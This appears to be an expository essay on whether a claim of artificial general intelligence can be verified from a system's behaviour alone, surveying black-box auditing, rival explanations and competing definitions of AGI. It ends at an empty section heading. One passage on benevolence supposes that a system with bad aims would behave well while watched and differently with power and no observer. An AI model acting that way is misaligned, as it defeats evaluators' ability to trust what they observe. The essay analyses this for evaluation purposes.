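# Can a claim of artificial general intelligence be verified from behaviour alone?

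## The claim and the examiner's position

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system with broad cognitive ability at about the human level or above. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), treats generality and level of ability as independent dimensions. A pocket calculator beats any person at arithmetic but isn't AGI, because it can do nothing else. The first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general even though they were barely articulate.

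People have proposed judging machines by what they do since at least 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing described his imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing expected that within about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of getting it right after five minutes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he offered the game in place of the question whether machines can think, which he found too meaningless to discuss. The interrogator never looks inside the machine or learns who built it. The question of whether anyone could verify a claim of AGI under the same restriction grew out of Turing's.

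The question is live in 2026 because in September Jensen Huang, chief executive of NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, said much the same of his company's model GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. In November Elon Musk announced superintelligence, but El Cronista reports in *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) that he did not identify a model or present specific evidence.

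### A stranger's system

Suppose a stranger offers an examiner the use of a system and claims that it is an AGI and that it is benevolent. She can type questions into a text window, attach files, give the system a web browser or a computer to run code on, and record its responses. The stranger will not tell her who built it, what it was trained on, how it works or where it runs. In the first week, the system proves two theorems from an unpublished problem sheet, finds the fault in a colleague's accounting software, writes a passable sonnet in Portuguese and replans a wedding for two hundred guests around a rail strike. What can she conclude about the stranger's claims from this behaviour?

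The examiner has recorded only the system's behaviour, which consists of its outputs for given inputs and their timing. The stranger is withholding the system's internals and its origin. The internals are the code, the architecture, the weights (the numbers that training adjusts in a neural network) and the intermediate computation that together produce the behaviour. The origin is who made the system, by what process, from what data and with how much computation. A developer can reveal one and withhold the other, for instance by publishing a model's weights without describing its training data. The examiner has only black-box access, which means access to behaviour but not to internals.

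People who audit AI systems use nearly the same division. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) distinguish black-box access, which is limited to queries, from white-box access to a system's inner workings and "outside-the-box" access to its development methods, documentation, data and the developer's own test results. White-box access lets an auditor mount stronger attacks on a model, interpret it more thoroughly and train it further to see what emerges. Outside-the-box access lets her target her tests better because she knows what went into the system. Casper and colleagues conclude that both allow substantially more scrutiny than queries alone.

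*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also ranks black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model, but argues that auditors should never get less. Queries give concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, are easy to repeat, and assume nothing about how the system works. A test that assumed a neural network would be useless on a machine of some other kind. The paper adds that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong for the stranger's system. An ordinary auditor knows whose product she is querying and can compare her results with what customers get, but the examiner doesn't know what produced the replies.

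### Proof, probability and failure to refute

To prove the stranger's claim from behaviour, the examiner would need a record that no system short of an AGI could have produced, and no finite record meets that condition. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) uses the old example of random typing. Random keystrokes have an astronomically small chance of spelling out sensible answers to every question in a test, so passing does not logically entail anything about what produced the answers. A more famous counterexample is the lookup table, an imagined store that holds a ready answer for every possible input and computes nothing else.

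We can soften the demand for proof by adding premises to the behavioural evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a reading on which passing a test is a "criterion" of intelligence, meaning that a pass does not entail intelligence by itself but does when combined with other truths about the world and the candidate. This is a reasonable way to judge a person, or a machine whose history is on file. It helps the examiner less because the stranger is withholding some of the truths she would most like to add.

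Evidence can make a hypothesis much more probable without entailing it, and later evidence can make it less probable again. The philosopher James Moor read Turing's test as providing evidence of this kind. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* notes an advantage of his reading, which is that one impressive game does not oblige anyone to ignore poor games afterwards. How strongly a pass supports the claim depends on the length of the questioning, the skill of the questioners and the number of independent sessions. Shieber distinguishes two kinds of inference involved here. Induction infers a general capacity to give good answers from a sample of them, and can go wrong if the sample was lucky. Abduction infers the best explanation of the good answers, and can go wrong if another explanation fits as well. Asking more questions of the same sort reduces the risk that the result was luck, but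 may do nothing to rule out a rival explanation.

The weakest standard is failure to refute, which a claim meets when an examiner tries to show that it is false and fails. This supports the claim only if the test would probably have exposed a false one. In 2014 some people announced that the program Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test because it fooled 33 percent of the judges in a competition. A program called PC Therapist had fooled 50 percent in 1991. The trials were very small, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are no strong grounds for extending either result to an average interrogator. Sometimes outsiders cannot even attempt a refutation, and then the lack of one does not support the claim. *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*, a 2023 essay from The Algorithmic Bridge, describes a hypothetical laboratory that announces AGI with a technical report whose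 tests nobody else can replicate.

To verify a claim about the stranger's system is to give evidence strong enough that a careful doubter should accept it. This standard is weaker than proof but much stronger than the absence of a refutation. Practical decisions call for the same standard. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that Microsoft would keep certain exclusive rights until AGI, and that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. (OpenAI (2026) reported that the companies amended their agreement again in April 2026.) With so much money at stake, such a panel could not reasonably wait for a logical proof, and it would be foolish to approve a declaration just because no member had yet found the system failing.

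### What intelligence is, and what is evidence of it

People often confuse the question of whether being intelligent *consists* in behaving in certain ways with the question of whether behaviour is good *evidence* of something further. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science includes both ideas among interpretations of Turing. On a behaviourist view, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if you think, while on an inductive view, success in the imitation game is evidence of thinking.

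Shieber offers two comparisons for the first question. Some people think intelligence is like fluency in Italian. If Pietro has talked to you in perfect Italian for an hour, it makes no sense to say he is only faking fluency, because talking like that is what fluency is. Others think intelligence is like a bad cold. Peter can cough and stay in bed without having a cold, because a cold has a hidden cause, a germ, which he may not have.

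A school nurse does not think a cold is the same thing as a cough and a running nose, so she would answer no to the first question if it were asked about colds. She would answer yes to the second, because she sends coughing children home and is nearly always right to. She examines the same cough more carefully on the morning of a mathematics exam because faking is then a more likely explanation, though her view of what a cold is has not changed.

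The philosopher Tim Maudlin holds the nurse's position about intelligence, or something close to it. He set it out in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which reported a February 2026 article in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. The four argue that current language models are already generally intelligent. They say we credit other people with understanding based on conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, they consider increasingly demanding tiers, from adequate conversation through olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems to revolutionary discoveries, and place frontier models past the first two.

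Maudlin replies that intelligence is not by definition a matter of behaviour. He argues that we infer it as the best explanation of behaviour, so we must use everything relevant we know, including that the speaker is a human being without a phone. He compares this to judging fruit in a grocery, where a glance is enough until you learn that many people have spent a long time making things that only look like fruit.

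This seems right, and it counts against treating the stranger's system exactly as one would treat a person. But when another commenter asked whether performance alone could ever persuade him, Maudlin said it could not, because of the lookup table. That goes further than his argument. The table shows only that good output does not *entail* intelligence. Whether good output is strong evidence depends on how likely it is that a table, or some other unintelligent device, is behind the window. He adds that language models prove such a device need not be impossibly large, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and his co-authors deny.

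In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that no other explanation competes with intelligence in the human case, because we do not yet fully understand how human minds work. For language models we have another explanation, the statistical optimization of word prediction, so Vannacci would want evidence that this mechanism cannot fully account for the behaviour. It is hard to see what evidence could meet this demand. Presumably some physical mechanism fully accounts for human behaviour too, and people will still be intelligent once neuroscience describes it. In any case, the examiner cannot apply Vannacci's test, because she does not know the mechanism.

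The examiner can leave open the question of whether intelligence consists in behaviour. Even if it does, she has only a sample of the behaviour, and she still has to find out who or what produced it.

### Why benevolence is a different kind of claim

The stranger made two claims, and they differ in logical form. The claim that a system *can* prove theorems of a certain difficulty means that it would do so on at least one occasion, so a single success, by its own work and without luck, proves the claim. Failure is weaker evidence, since a system may fail because the instructions were poor, the time was short or it declined to take part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a machine that refuses to lie, which would lose the imitation game as soon as it was asked "Are you a machine?", however intelligent it was. A claim of AGI combines many claims of ability, so no single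 success can prove all of it, but each success proves part of it.

Benevolence means having aims that lead a system to act well towards people, even when nobody is watching. A system has an ability if it succeeds in at least one situation, but it is benevolent only if it acts well in every situation. One clear betrayal therefore refutes a claim of benevolence, while a thousand kind and careful answers don't show how the system would act in situations the examiner did not try. These include the ones she cares about most, in which the system has real power and no observer.

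A second difference concerns pretence. A job applicant who cannot add will fail an arithmetic test however much he wants the job, but a dishonest applicant can easily avoid stealing while the manager watches, because he wants the job. Similarly, a system with bad aims and enough understanding of its position would have a motive to behave well for the examiner. The formal version of this difficulty is an indistinguishability theorem, a proof that different systems can yield the same observations.

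### Rival explanations of an impressive week

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. For any one rival, Bayes' theorem gives the rule, where $E$ is what the examiner has observed:

$$\frac{P(\text{AGI}\mid E)}{P(\text{rival}\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid \text{AGI})}{P(E\mid \text{rival})}\times\frac{P(\text{AGI})}{P(\text{rival})}$$

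Suppose the examiner thinks that an AGI would prove the two theorems with probability 0.9, and that a feeble chatbot would do so with probability 0.001. The proofs then multiply the odds of AGI against the chatbot by 900. But a team of hidden mathematicians would also prove them with probability of about 0.9, so the proofs leave the odds of AGI against the mathematicians roughly unchanged. How impressive a performance looks is therefore a poor guide to its value as evidence. She needs performances that the rivals to AGI would probably not produce, so she has to identify those rivals. She should consider five.

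1. People are doing the work. Moor's own example of evidence that would overturn a pass was the discovery that a human had been running the machine by remote control. The people need not answer everything; a machine could handle the easy questions and pass on the hard ones.

2. The system is a known model under a new name. The stranger may have rented a commercial model and put a fresh interface in front of it. Its abilities are then real, and if that model is an AGI, so is this. But the stranger has hidden a public record of strengths and failures that the examiner could have consulted, and she may be about to credit an old system with being a new one.

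3. The answers were in store. Nobody needs a table of every possible input to impress an examiner whose questions are predictable. A large collection of good answers to likely questions would do.

4. The system trained on the test. Here it does compute its answers, but it has practised on the same problems or close relatives of them, so that its score overstates what it could do elsewhere. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes the complaint about the SAT and the bar exam in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024): such tests fail to distinguish a system that regurgitates its training data from one with flexible ability. The examiner's problem sheet was unpublished, which helps, though only if its problems are unlike the published ones.

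5. Several narrow systems share one interface. A dispatcher sends the theorem to a theorem prover and the sonnet to a verse generator, and nothing behind the window is general. The AGI Society raises a related point about the September claims: abilities shown across several AI systems are not necessarily abilities of the one under discussion.

The fifth is less clear-cut. Musser reports that language models now call on other programs to handle tasks they do poorly, and a person who uses a calculator is still one person. The line between a general system with tools and a bundle of specialists depends partly on how one defines the system. The wedding is better evidence on this point than the sonnet, because some person or system had to combine timetables, budgets and the feelings of two families in a single plan.

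Several of these explanations can be true together, and the list may be incomplete. The principle from inductive logic guarantees high confidence only when the evidence has made *all* the credible alternatives unlikely by comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies this gap in an argument that no human could physically work through a test-passing program by hand, because ruling out that one imitation of intelligence does not rule out every other. The examiner can exclude hidden mathematicians because she has thought of them, but she also has to leave some probability for an unintelligent device of a kind that nobody has yet imagined.

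## Choosing a definition that can be tested

The examiner can't estimate the odds that the stranger's system is an AGI until she knows what he means by the term. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) imagines a company that invites you to try its new AI. You ask it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorize your phone number, and it fails at both. The company replies that it has built a *human-level* AI, and that most people would fail too. This may be true, but if the company had promised a general intelligence, you might reasonably have called the promise false on the same evidence.

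Yampolskiy's own definition requires a general intelligence to be able to learn anything that any other agent can learn. He concludes that humans are not general intelligences. One of his examples comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Suppose a surgeon cut the million or so fibres of an infant's optic nerve and reconnected them in a random order. The signal would contain the same information as before, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. An AGI in Yampolskiy's sense would have no such limits, and he equates it with superintelligence.

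A claim to be general in this sense, like the claim of benevolence, covers every case, so no number of successes would establish it. If this is what the stranger means, the examiner should tell him at the start that her tests could disprove his claim but not prove it. Most people who announce an AGI mean something weaker, and several weaker definitions are much easier to test.

### Definitions by performance

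OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't mention a system's internal workings, so it looks well suited to an examiner who can observe only behaviour. It also sets a high standard, because no person outperforms other people at most kinds of paid work. An excellent tax accountant, for example, is usually a mediocre translator and a poor animator. A machine could therefore match the most capable person in every respect and still fail to meet the definition.

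*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) supports the charter's focus on results but identifies two problems with its definition. Some tasks that we associate with intelligence, such as making art or understanding other people's feelings, have no well-defined economic value. And a system that could do valuable work produces no economic value until somebody deploys it, which legal or ethical concerns may prevent. The examiner would face a third problem when planning her tests, because she would have to decide whether "most" refers to occupations or to hours worked. A system might outperform people in most occupations but not in most hours worked, if the jobs it cannot do employ the most people.

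Morris and colleagues reviewed nine existing definitions and proposed a grid instead of a single threshold. One axis is generality. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The other axis is performance. An "Emerging" system is equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. "Skilled" means having the skill being tested, so for English composition the examiner would compare the system only with adults who are literate and fluent in English.

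A Competent AGI performs at the Competent level or better on *most* cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues classed the leading language models of the time as Emerging AGI, because they wrote short essays competently but were weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy. They think the Competent level fits most earlier ideas of AGI, but that the charter's threshold belongs two levels higher, at Exceptional. So two people using different thresholds could disagree about whether a system is an AGI even if they agree about everything it does.

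The first of the paper's six principles is to judge capabilities and not processes, so an AGI need not be conscious, or think or understand as people do. The definition still depends on one fact about the process, which is whether a machine does the work. The bottom row of the grid, Level 0, is for things that are not AI, and its example of a *general* system is Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service through which people do small online tasks for pay. A well-chosen group of these workers could match the median skilled adult at nearly anything, but it would still belong at Level 0 because the workers are people. The charter also requires that a machine do the work, in the words "highly autonomous". The examiner has to establish this separately, however good the performance is.

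She also has to decide what counts as one task. Suppose she lists 100 tasks, and the stranger's system reaches the median skilled adult on 60 of them. That makes it a Competent AGI. A colleague then objects that the other 40 are too coarse and splits each into two, and the system fails all 80. It now passes 60 of 140 tasks, or 43 percent, so it no longer qualifies as a Competent AGI, though the system itself hasn't changed. Morris and colleagues concede that unambiguous classification will require a standardized benchmark of tasks, which their paper does not supply.

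Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, go further towards supplying a list. They define an AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. They base their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built this theory from about a century of test results using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues take ten broad abilities from the theory, each worth 10 points out of 100, and under each they list narrower abilities with sample questions. The questions are often easy, such as one that asks for the net force on a two-kilogram object moving at a constant three metres per second (zero). They applied the test to two of OpenAI's models.

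| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

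The paper chooses equal weights to give breadth priority, and different weights would change the totals. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double, GPT-5 would score 66 percent with the same answers. Its score of 57 percent therefore does not mean that it had covered 57 percent of the distance to AGI. The weights do not affect whether a system qualifies as an AGI, because that requires 100 percent, which means full marks on every ability. Splitting a task into several does not affect this either, because the system has to pass all of them, not just a majority.

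The examiner could do much of this through her text window. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their definition as a collection of well-scoped tasks that anyone can assess by hand, using the best tests available at the time. To check long-term memory, she could tell the system on Monday to write all dates in the French style, talk about other things, and see on Friday whether it still does so without a reminder. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage but full marks in mathematics, so a simple test like this can reveal a weakness that a mathematics test would miss.

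That same pair of scores shows a risk in borrowing tests from psychology. People who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in the others, so a psychologist can test a few and infer a good deal about the rest. We would expect a person with perfect mathematics but no ability to form new memories only after a brain injury. These correlations may not hold among machines, so a machine's success on the tested tasks is weaker evidence of how it would do on untested ones.

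Hendrycks and colleagues also want to know whether a system has the underlying abilities or gets round their absence with what they call compensatory strategies, which is difficult to tell from behaviour. Suppose the stranger's system writes everything it is told into a file and searches the file before each reply. It would remember the French dates, but whether the file counts as memory or as a substitute for it is a question about internals, and she might never notice the file. She can make the substitute less likely to succeed by testing skills that are hard to write down, such as imitating a friend's sense of humour after a week of conversation. But if the file does everything a memory would do, a definition based on performance gives her no reason to mark the system down.

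A system could meet the charter's definition but not Hendrycks and colleagues', or the reverse. A system that keeps excellent notes but forms no memories might do most paid work better than the people who now do it, which would satisfy the charter, but still fail a strict reading of the ten abilities. A system that resembles a well-educated adult in every respect would score 100 percent on those abilities but would not outperform specialists at most kinds of work. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and describe their target as human-level AI, not economy-level AI.

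### Universal intelligence

Each of these definitions needs someone to choose the tasks. Shane Legg, who is also one of the authors of the Levels paper, had earlier tried with Marcus Hutter to avoid that choice by including every task there is. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and took their common core to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula turns this into a number:

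$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, considered purely as a rule that selects the next action from the record of everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. The rewards define the goal.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program can describe (including its probabilities, where chance is involved) and whose total reward stays within a bound.
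- $V_\mu^{\pi}$ is the reward that the agent can expect to collect in $\mu$. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, scale it to lie between 0 and 1. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma_t$ is a discount that makes distant rewards count for less, then $V_\mu^{\pi}$ is the expected value of $\sum_t\gamma_t r_t$ divided by $\sum_t\gamma_t$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, whereas a typical random string of that length has no description much shorter than itself.
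- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the sum. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.

The weights have to fall off, because infinitely many environments with the same positive weight would have an infinite total. Legg and Hutter give more complex environments less weight because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, as part of intelligence. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also yields 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues with 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. When simple environments carry most of the weight, an agent that expects simple patterns does well on average.

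The formula ranks some familiar cases sensibly. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a high reward in one fairly complex environment and little elsewhere, so its universal intelligence is very low. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

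The formula has no term for what is inside the agent. Legg and Hutter say they would not care if a high scorer were a gigantic table of ready-made answers. Because it ignores the agent's internals, the definition is as favourable as possible for an examiner with black-box access.

Nobody can compute the number. To find the shortest program that describes an environment, you would have to check every shorter program, but some of these run forever without producing anything, and there is no general method for telling which ones will finish. The sum also has infinitely many terms, and an examiner has only limited time.

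Legg and Hutter regard the formula as a definition, which practical tests can only approximate. They suggest generating random programs, treating each as an environment, and weighting the agent's rewards by the length of the program. $K$ can be replaced with computable complexity measures that include running time. An older sequence-prediction test, the C-Test, already used such a measure. On its scale, continuing "a, d, g, j" with "m" has complexity 9, and people who took the test got intuitively reasonable results. Legg and Veness (2011) also approximate the universal intelligence measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They call it "only asymptotically computable", which means that longer computation brings the estimate closer to the true value but never determines it exactly.

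The examiner would face two further obstacles with the stranger's system. Legg and Hutter point out that if she works through environments in order, from short programs to long ones, she must reset the agent between them, or it could learn the order and exploit it. She can ask the stranger to reset the system, but she can't check that he did. She also has to get the system to pursue the rewards. Legg and Hutter compare this to training animals with food, where the experimenter may be unable to tell whether an animal can't solve the task or hasn't understood what the task is. The examiner can at least tell a language model to maximize a number, but that doesn't guarantee that it will try.

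### How the weights decide the ranking

Even if someone solved all of these difficulties, a more fundamental one would remain, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore relative to a *reference machine*, an idealized computer that can run any program written for it, and the length of the shortest program for the same environment differs between machines.

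Suppose there are two agents and only two environments, A and B. On the first reference machine, the shortest description of A is one bit long and that of B is three bits long, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. On the second machine, the lengths are swapped, and so are the weights.

| | Reward in A | Reward in B | Total with weights 1/2, 1/8 | Total with weights 1/8, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
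| Agent 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.300 | 0.450 |

Agent 1's first total is 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.475. It scores well above agent 2 on the first machine and well below it on the second, though neither agent's behaviour changes. A much smaller change than a full swap of the weights would also reverse the ranking. Agent 1 leads by 0.5 in A and trails by 0.6 in B, so its total is higher whenever A weighs more than 1.2 times as much as B. Agent 2 therefore has the higher total if the two descriptions are equally long, but if A's is one bit shorter, A weighs twice as much and agent 1 does.

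Computer scientists usually dismiss this kind of dependence because of an invariance theorem. One reference machine can always run a program that imitates another, so changing the machine changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits. A few hundred bits do not matter when you want to know whether a file of a billion bits is compressible. But in the formula for universal intelligence the complexity is an exponent, so a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. The short programs, for which a few bits make the most difference, also carry nearly all the weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100.

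Leike and Hutter proved that an agent's universal intelligence can depend heavily on the choice of reference machine. Their main example is AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter defined earlier. No computer could run AIXI, but it has the highest possible universal intelligence on its own reference machine. One can define an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9 percent of the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter use a similar construction, in which departing from a favoured course of action leads to permanent zero reward, to show that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the top score on some machine.

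Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. If one did, its total would be higher on every machine, and the ranking of those two agents would be objective. But if two agents ever behave differently, there is a computable environment that leads up to the point where they differ, then rewards one choice for ever and punishes the other. However clever an agent is, a less clever one will earn more reward in some environment.

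Legg and Hutter recognized in 2007 that rankings could change with the machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if everyone used simple machines, and they may be right, since the machines in the 2015 proofs are plainly contrived. But nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter describe one attempt to find a stable probability distribution over machines, based on how easily they imitate one another. It failed because no such distribution exists. Another idea is to admit only machines that a standard machine can imitate with a short program, but someone still has to choose the standard machine, as Leike repeats in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

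Other critics reject the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that intelligence is linked to good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. The examiner's objection is practical. She wants to know whether the system could run a hospital's appointments or find fraud in a set of accounts, and she doesn't judge the importance of either task by how short a program could describe it.

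Bennett (2025) argues in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* that it is a mistake to treat intelligence as a property of software alone. A program's success also depends on the hardware that runs it and the surroundings in which someone judges the result, and changing either can make it fail. This objection is less of a problem for an examiner than for someone who has only the source code, because the examiner observes the program, hardware and surroundings working together. Bennett proposes calling a system an AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, who can plan useful experiments, carry them out and learn cause and effect from the results.

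An examiner who uses universal intelligence still has to choose tasks. The choice of reference machine has the same effect as the choice between 100 tasks and 140, and is harder to see. She can fix her weights before testing and check afterwards whether the verdict stays the same under other reasonable weights. A system that passes under all of them has a much better claim than one that passes only under the stranger's weights.

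### Definitions by mechanism

Some people think AGI should not be defined by performance. Thane Ruthenis, who writes on AI alignment, holds that there is a correct algorithm for general intelligence, that humans run it, and that an AGI is a system that runs it too. Other systems may approximate it, he says, much as a Taylor polynomial approximates a function near a chosen point.

The polynomial $x-x^3/6$ closely approximates $\sin x$ near zero. At $x=0.5$, both give 0.479 to three decimal places, but at $x=3$ the sine is 0.14 and the polynomial is −1.5. Someone who tested only values between −0.5 and 0.5 and assumed the match continued would be badly wrong about values further out.

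Ruthenis expects approximations to general intelligence to fail in similar ways. They might need far more computation for the same result. They might be brilliant at some problems and worse than a toddler at others, depending on their training data. They might be unable to open up a new field without a real general intelligence to guide them. Or they might act coherently for a long time but eventually start producing noise.

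All of these are differences in behaviour, so on this definition too the examiner might learn something through her window. You can show that a Taylor polynomial is only an approximation by testing it away from the point it was built around. Similarly, she would need to test a trained system away from its training data, but the stranger is withholding that data. A question that seems exotic to her may be very similar to those the system has practised. She would have the same problem with the researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as the ability to acquire new skills efficiently, because applying it requires an account of what the system had experienced beforehand.

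Ruthenis is more pessimistic, claiming that nobody can reliably distinguish a weak AGI, at or below the human level, from a very capable lesser system by visible behaviour alone. The most promising test he can think of is to train a system on everything people knew up to some date and see whether it can make later discoveries. If the gap between that date and the discoveries is short, most of the thinking behind each discovery may already be in the data. A biologist who lacks some insight from physics might have to work it out from first principles, whereas a language model trained on both fields can combine them. If the gap is long, say from 1940 to 2020, combining existing ideas will not be enough, but most humans would fail too, and so would a weak AGI. A suitable gap may exist between these extremes. Ruthenis doubts that anyone knows how to find it, though he allows that the problem may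 be solvable.

One critic proposed removing a single field from the training data, such as the theory of computational complexity, and then giving the system the problems that led people to invent it. Reinventing the field would be substantial evidence of general intelligence, though not proof. This seems a better experiment than the one with dates, since the experimenter can choose a field of moderate difficulty. But the examiner cannot perform it, because she would have to control the training or at least trust somebody's account of it.

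The same critic asked how Ruthenis knows that *people* are generally intelligent. Ruthenis cited introspection, which he extends to others, and the fact that humans have yet to encounter anything in the universe that they cannot model. The critic would rely mainly on the fact that people do science. Both that fact and the second part of Ruthenis's answer are evidence from behaviour. If such behaviour is good evidence of general intelligence in people, similar behaviour should be some evidence of it in a machine, even if it is weaker evidence because other explanations are available. Ruthenis's claim is therefore best read as applying to weak systems and short examinations. A system that built one new science after another, in widely separated fields, would make his claim very hard to defend.

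A deeper reply is that the definition may not pick out any single thing. Another participant suggested that there are many cognitive algorithms, which vary along many dimensions, and that people apply the word "generality" to some combination of them. If so, asking whether a system really has general intelligence, beyond everything it can do, is like asking whether an athlete who excels at ten sports really has athleticism. Ruthenis replies that if each species had only its own special-purpose tricks, we should expect some animals to do useful things for reasons we can't understand, and he thinks this never happens. His argument has some force, but it shows at most that human minds can do whatever animal minds do. Generality could still be a matter of degree, with people merely a long way up the scale.

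Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue for leaving hidden intelligence out of evaluation. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks, which requires no assumption about what produces the performance. As evidence, they show that models that do better on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, do not necessarily do better on LMArena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. This is weak evidence against an underlying ability, because ARC might measure that ability badly and users may prefer answers for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

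Dhar and colleagues' positive proposal suits the examiner better, but somebody still has to choose its distribution of tasks, just as somebody has to choose the reference machine in Legg and Hutter's formula. Because an average can hide a great deal, they also measure how closely a model's successes cluster along a scale of difficulty. By their formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1, and none beyond, has a generality of about 3.5, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 10 has a generality of only about 0.11. The weaker model is thus rated about thirty times more general, so a report of breadth is of little use to the examiner unless it also gives the level of ability.

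Ruthenis could reasonably answer that his aim is to predict what a system will do in conditions that nobody has tried. For that purpose, it matters a good deal whether the system runs a general algorithm or a patchwork that has worked so far. The examiner can accept this and still use a performance definition to decide whether the stranger's claim is true. But she must not report that the system "has general intelligence" after verifying only that it "performs like a skilled adult on these tasks", because the second does not imply the first.

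Before the first session, she should ask the stranger to write down his definition, including the tasks, the people she will compare the system with, and the score that would count as success. Otherwise he can drop the tasks his system fails, and a sceptic can keep adding tasks until it fails one. The table shows what she would have to observe under each definition, and whether she could reach a verdict without knowing the system's internals or origin.

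| Definition | What she would have to observe | Does ignorance of internals or origin block the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | The system does most kinds of economically valuable work better than people, largely unaided | Only in part: she must rule out human help |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | At least the median skilled adult's level on most of an agreed list of cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | Only in part: she must rule out human help, and check that the "new" skills are new to the system |
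| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Full marks on every ability | Mostly no, unless she insists on telling an ability from a perfect substitute |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Rewards in every computable environment, of which she can only sample a few | No; the obstacles are computing the score and choosing the reference machine |
| Learning whatever any agent can learn (Yampolskiy) | Success at every learnable task | No, but no finite record is enough |
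| Artificial scientist (Bennett) | Useful experiments, and learning from them, across as many fields as a human scientist could enter | In part: she needs to know which results the system had already met |
| Efficient acquisition of skills (Chollet) | New skills, and how much experience the system needed for them | Yes, ignorance of origin does |
| The general algorithm itself (Ruthenis) | Success far outside anything in the training data, which would still be indirect evidence | Yes, ignorance of both does |

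## Finding out what is answering

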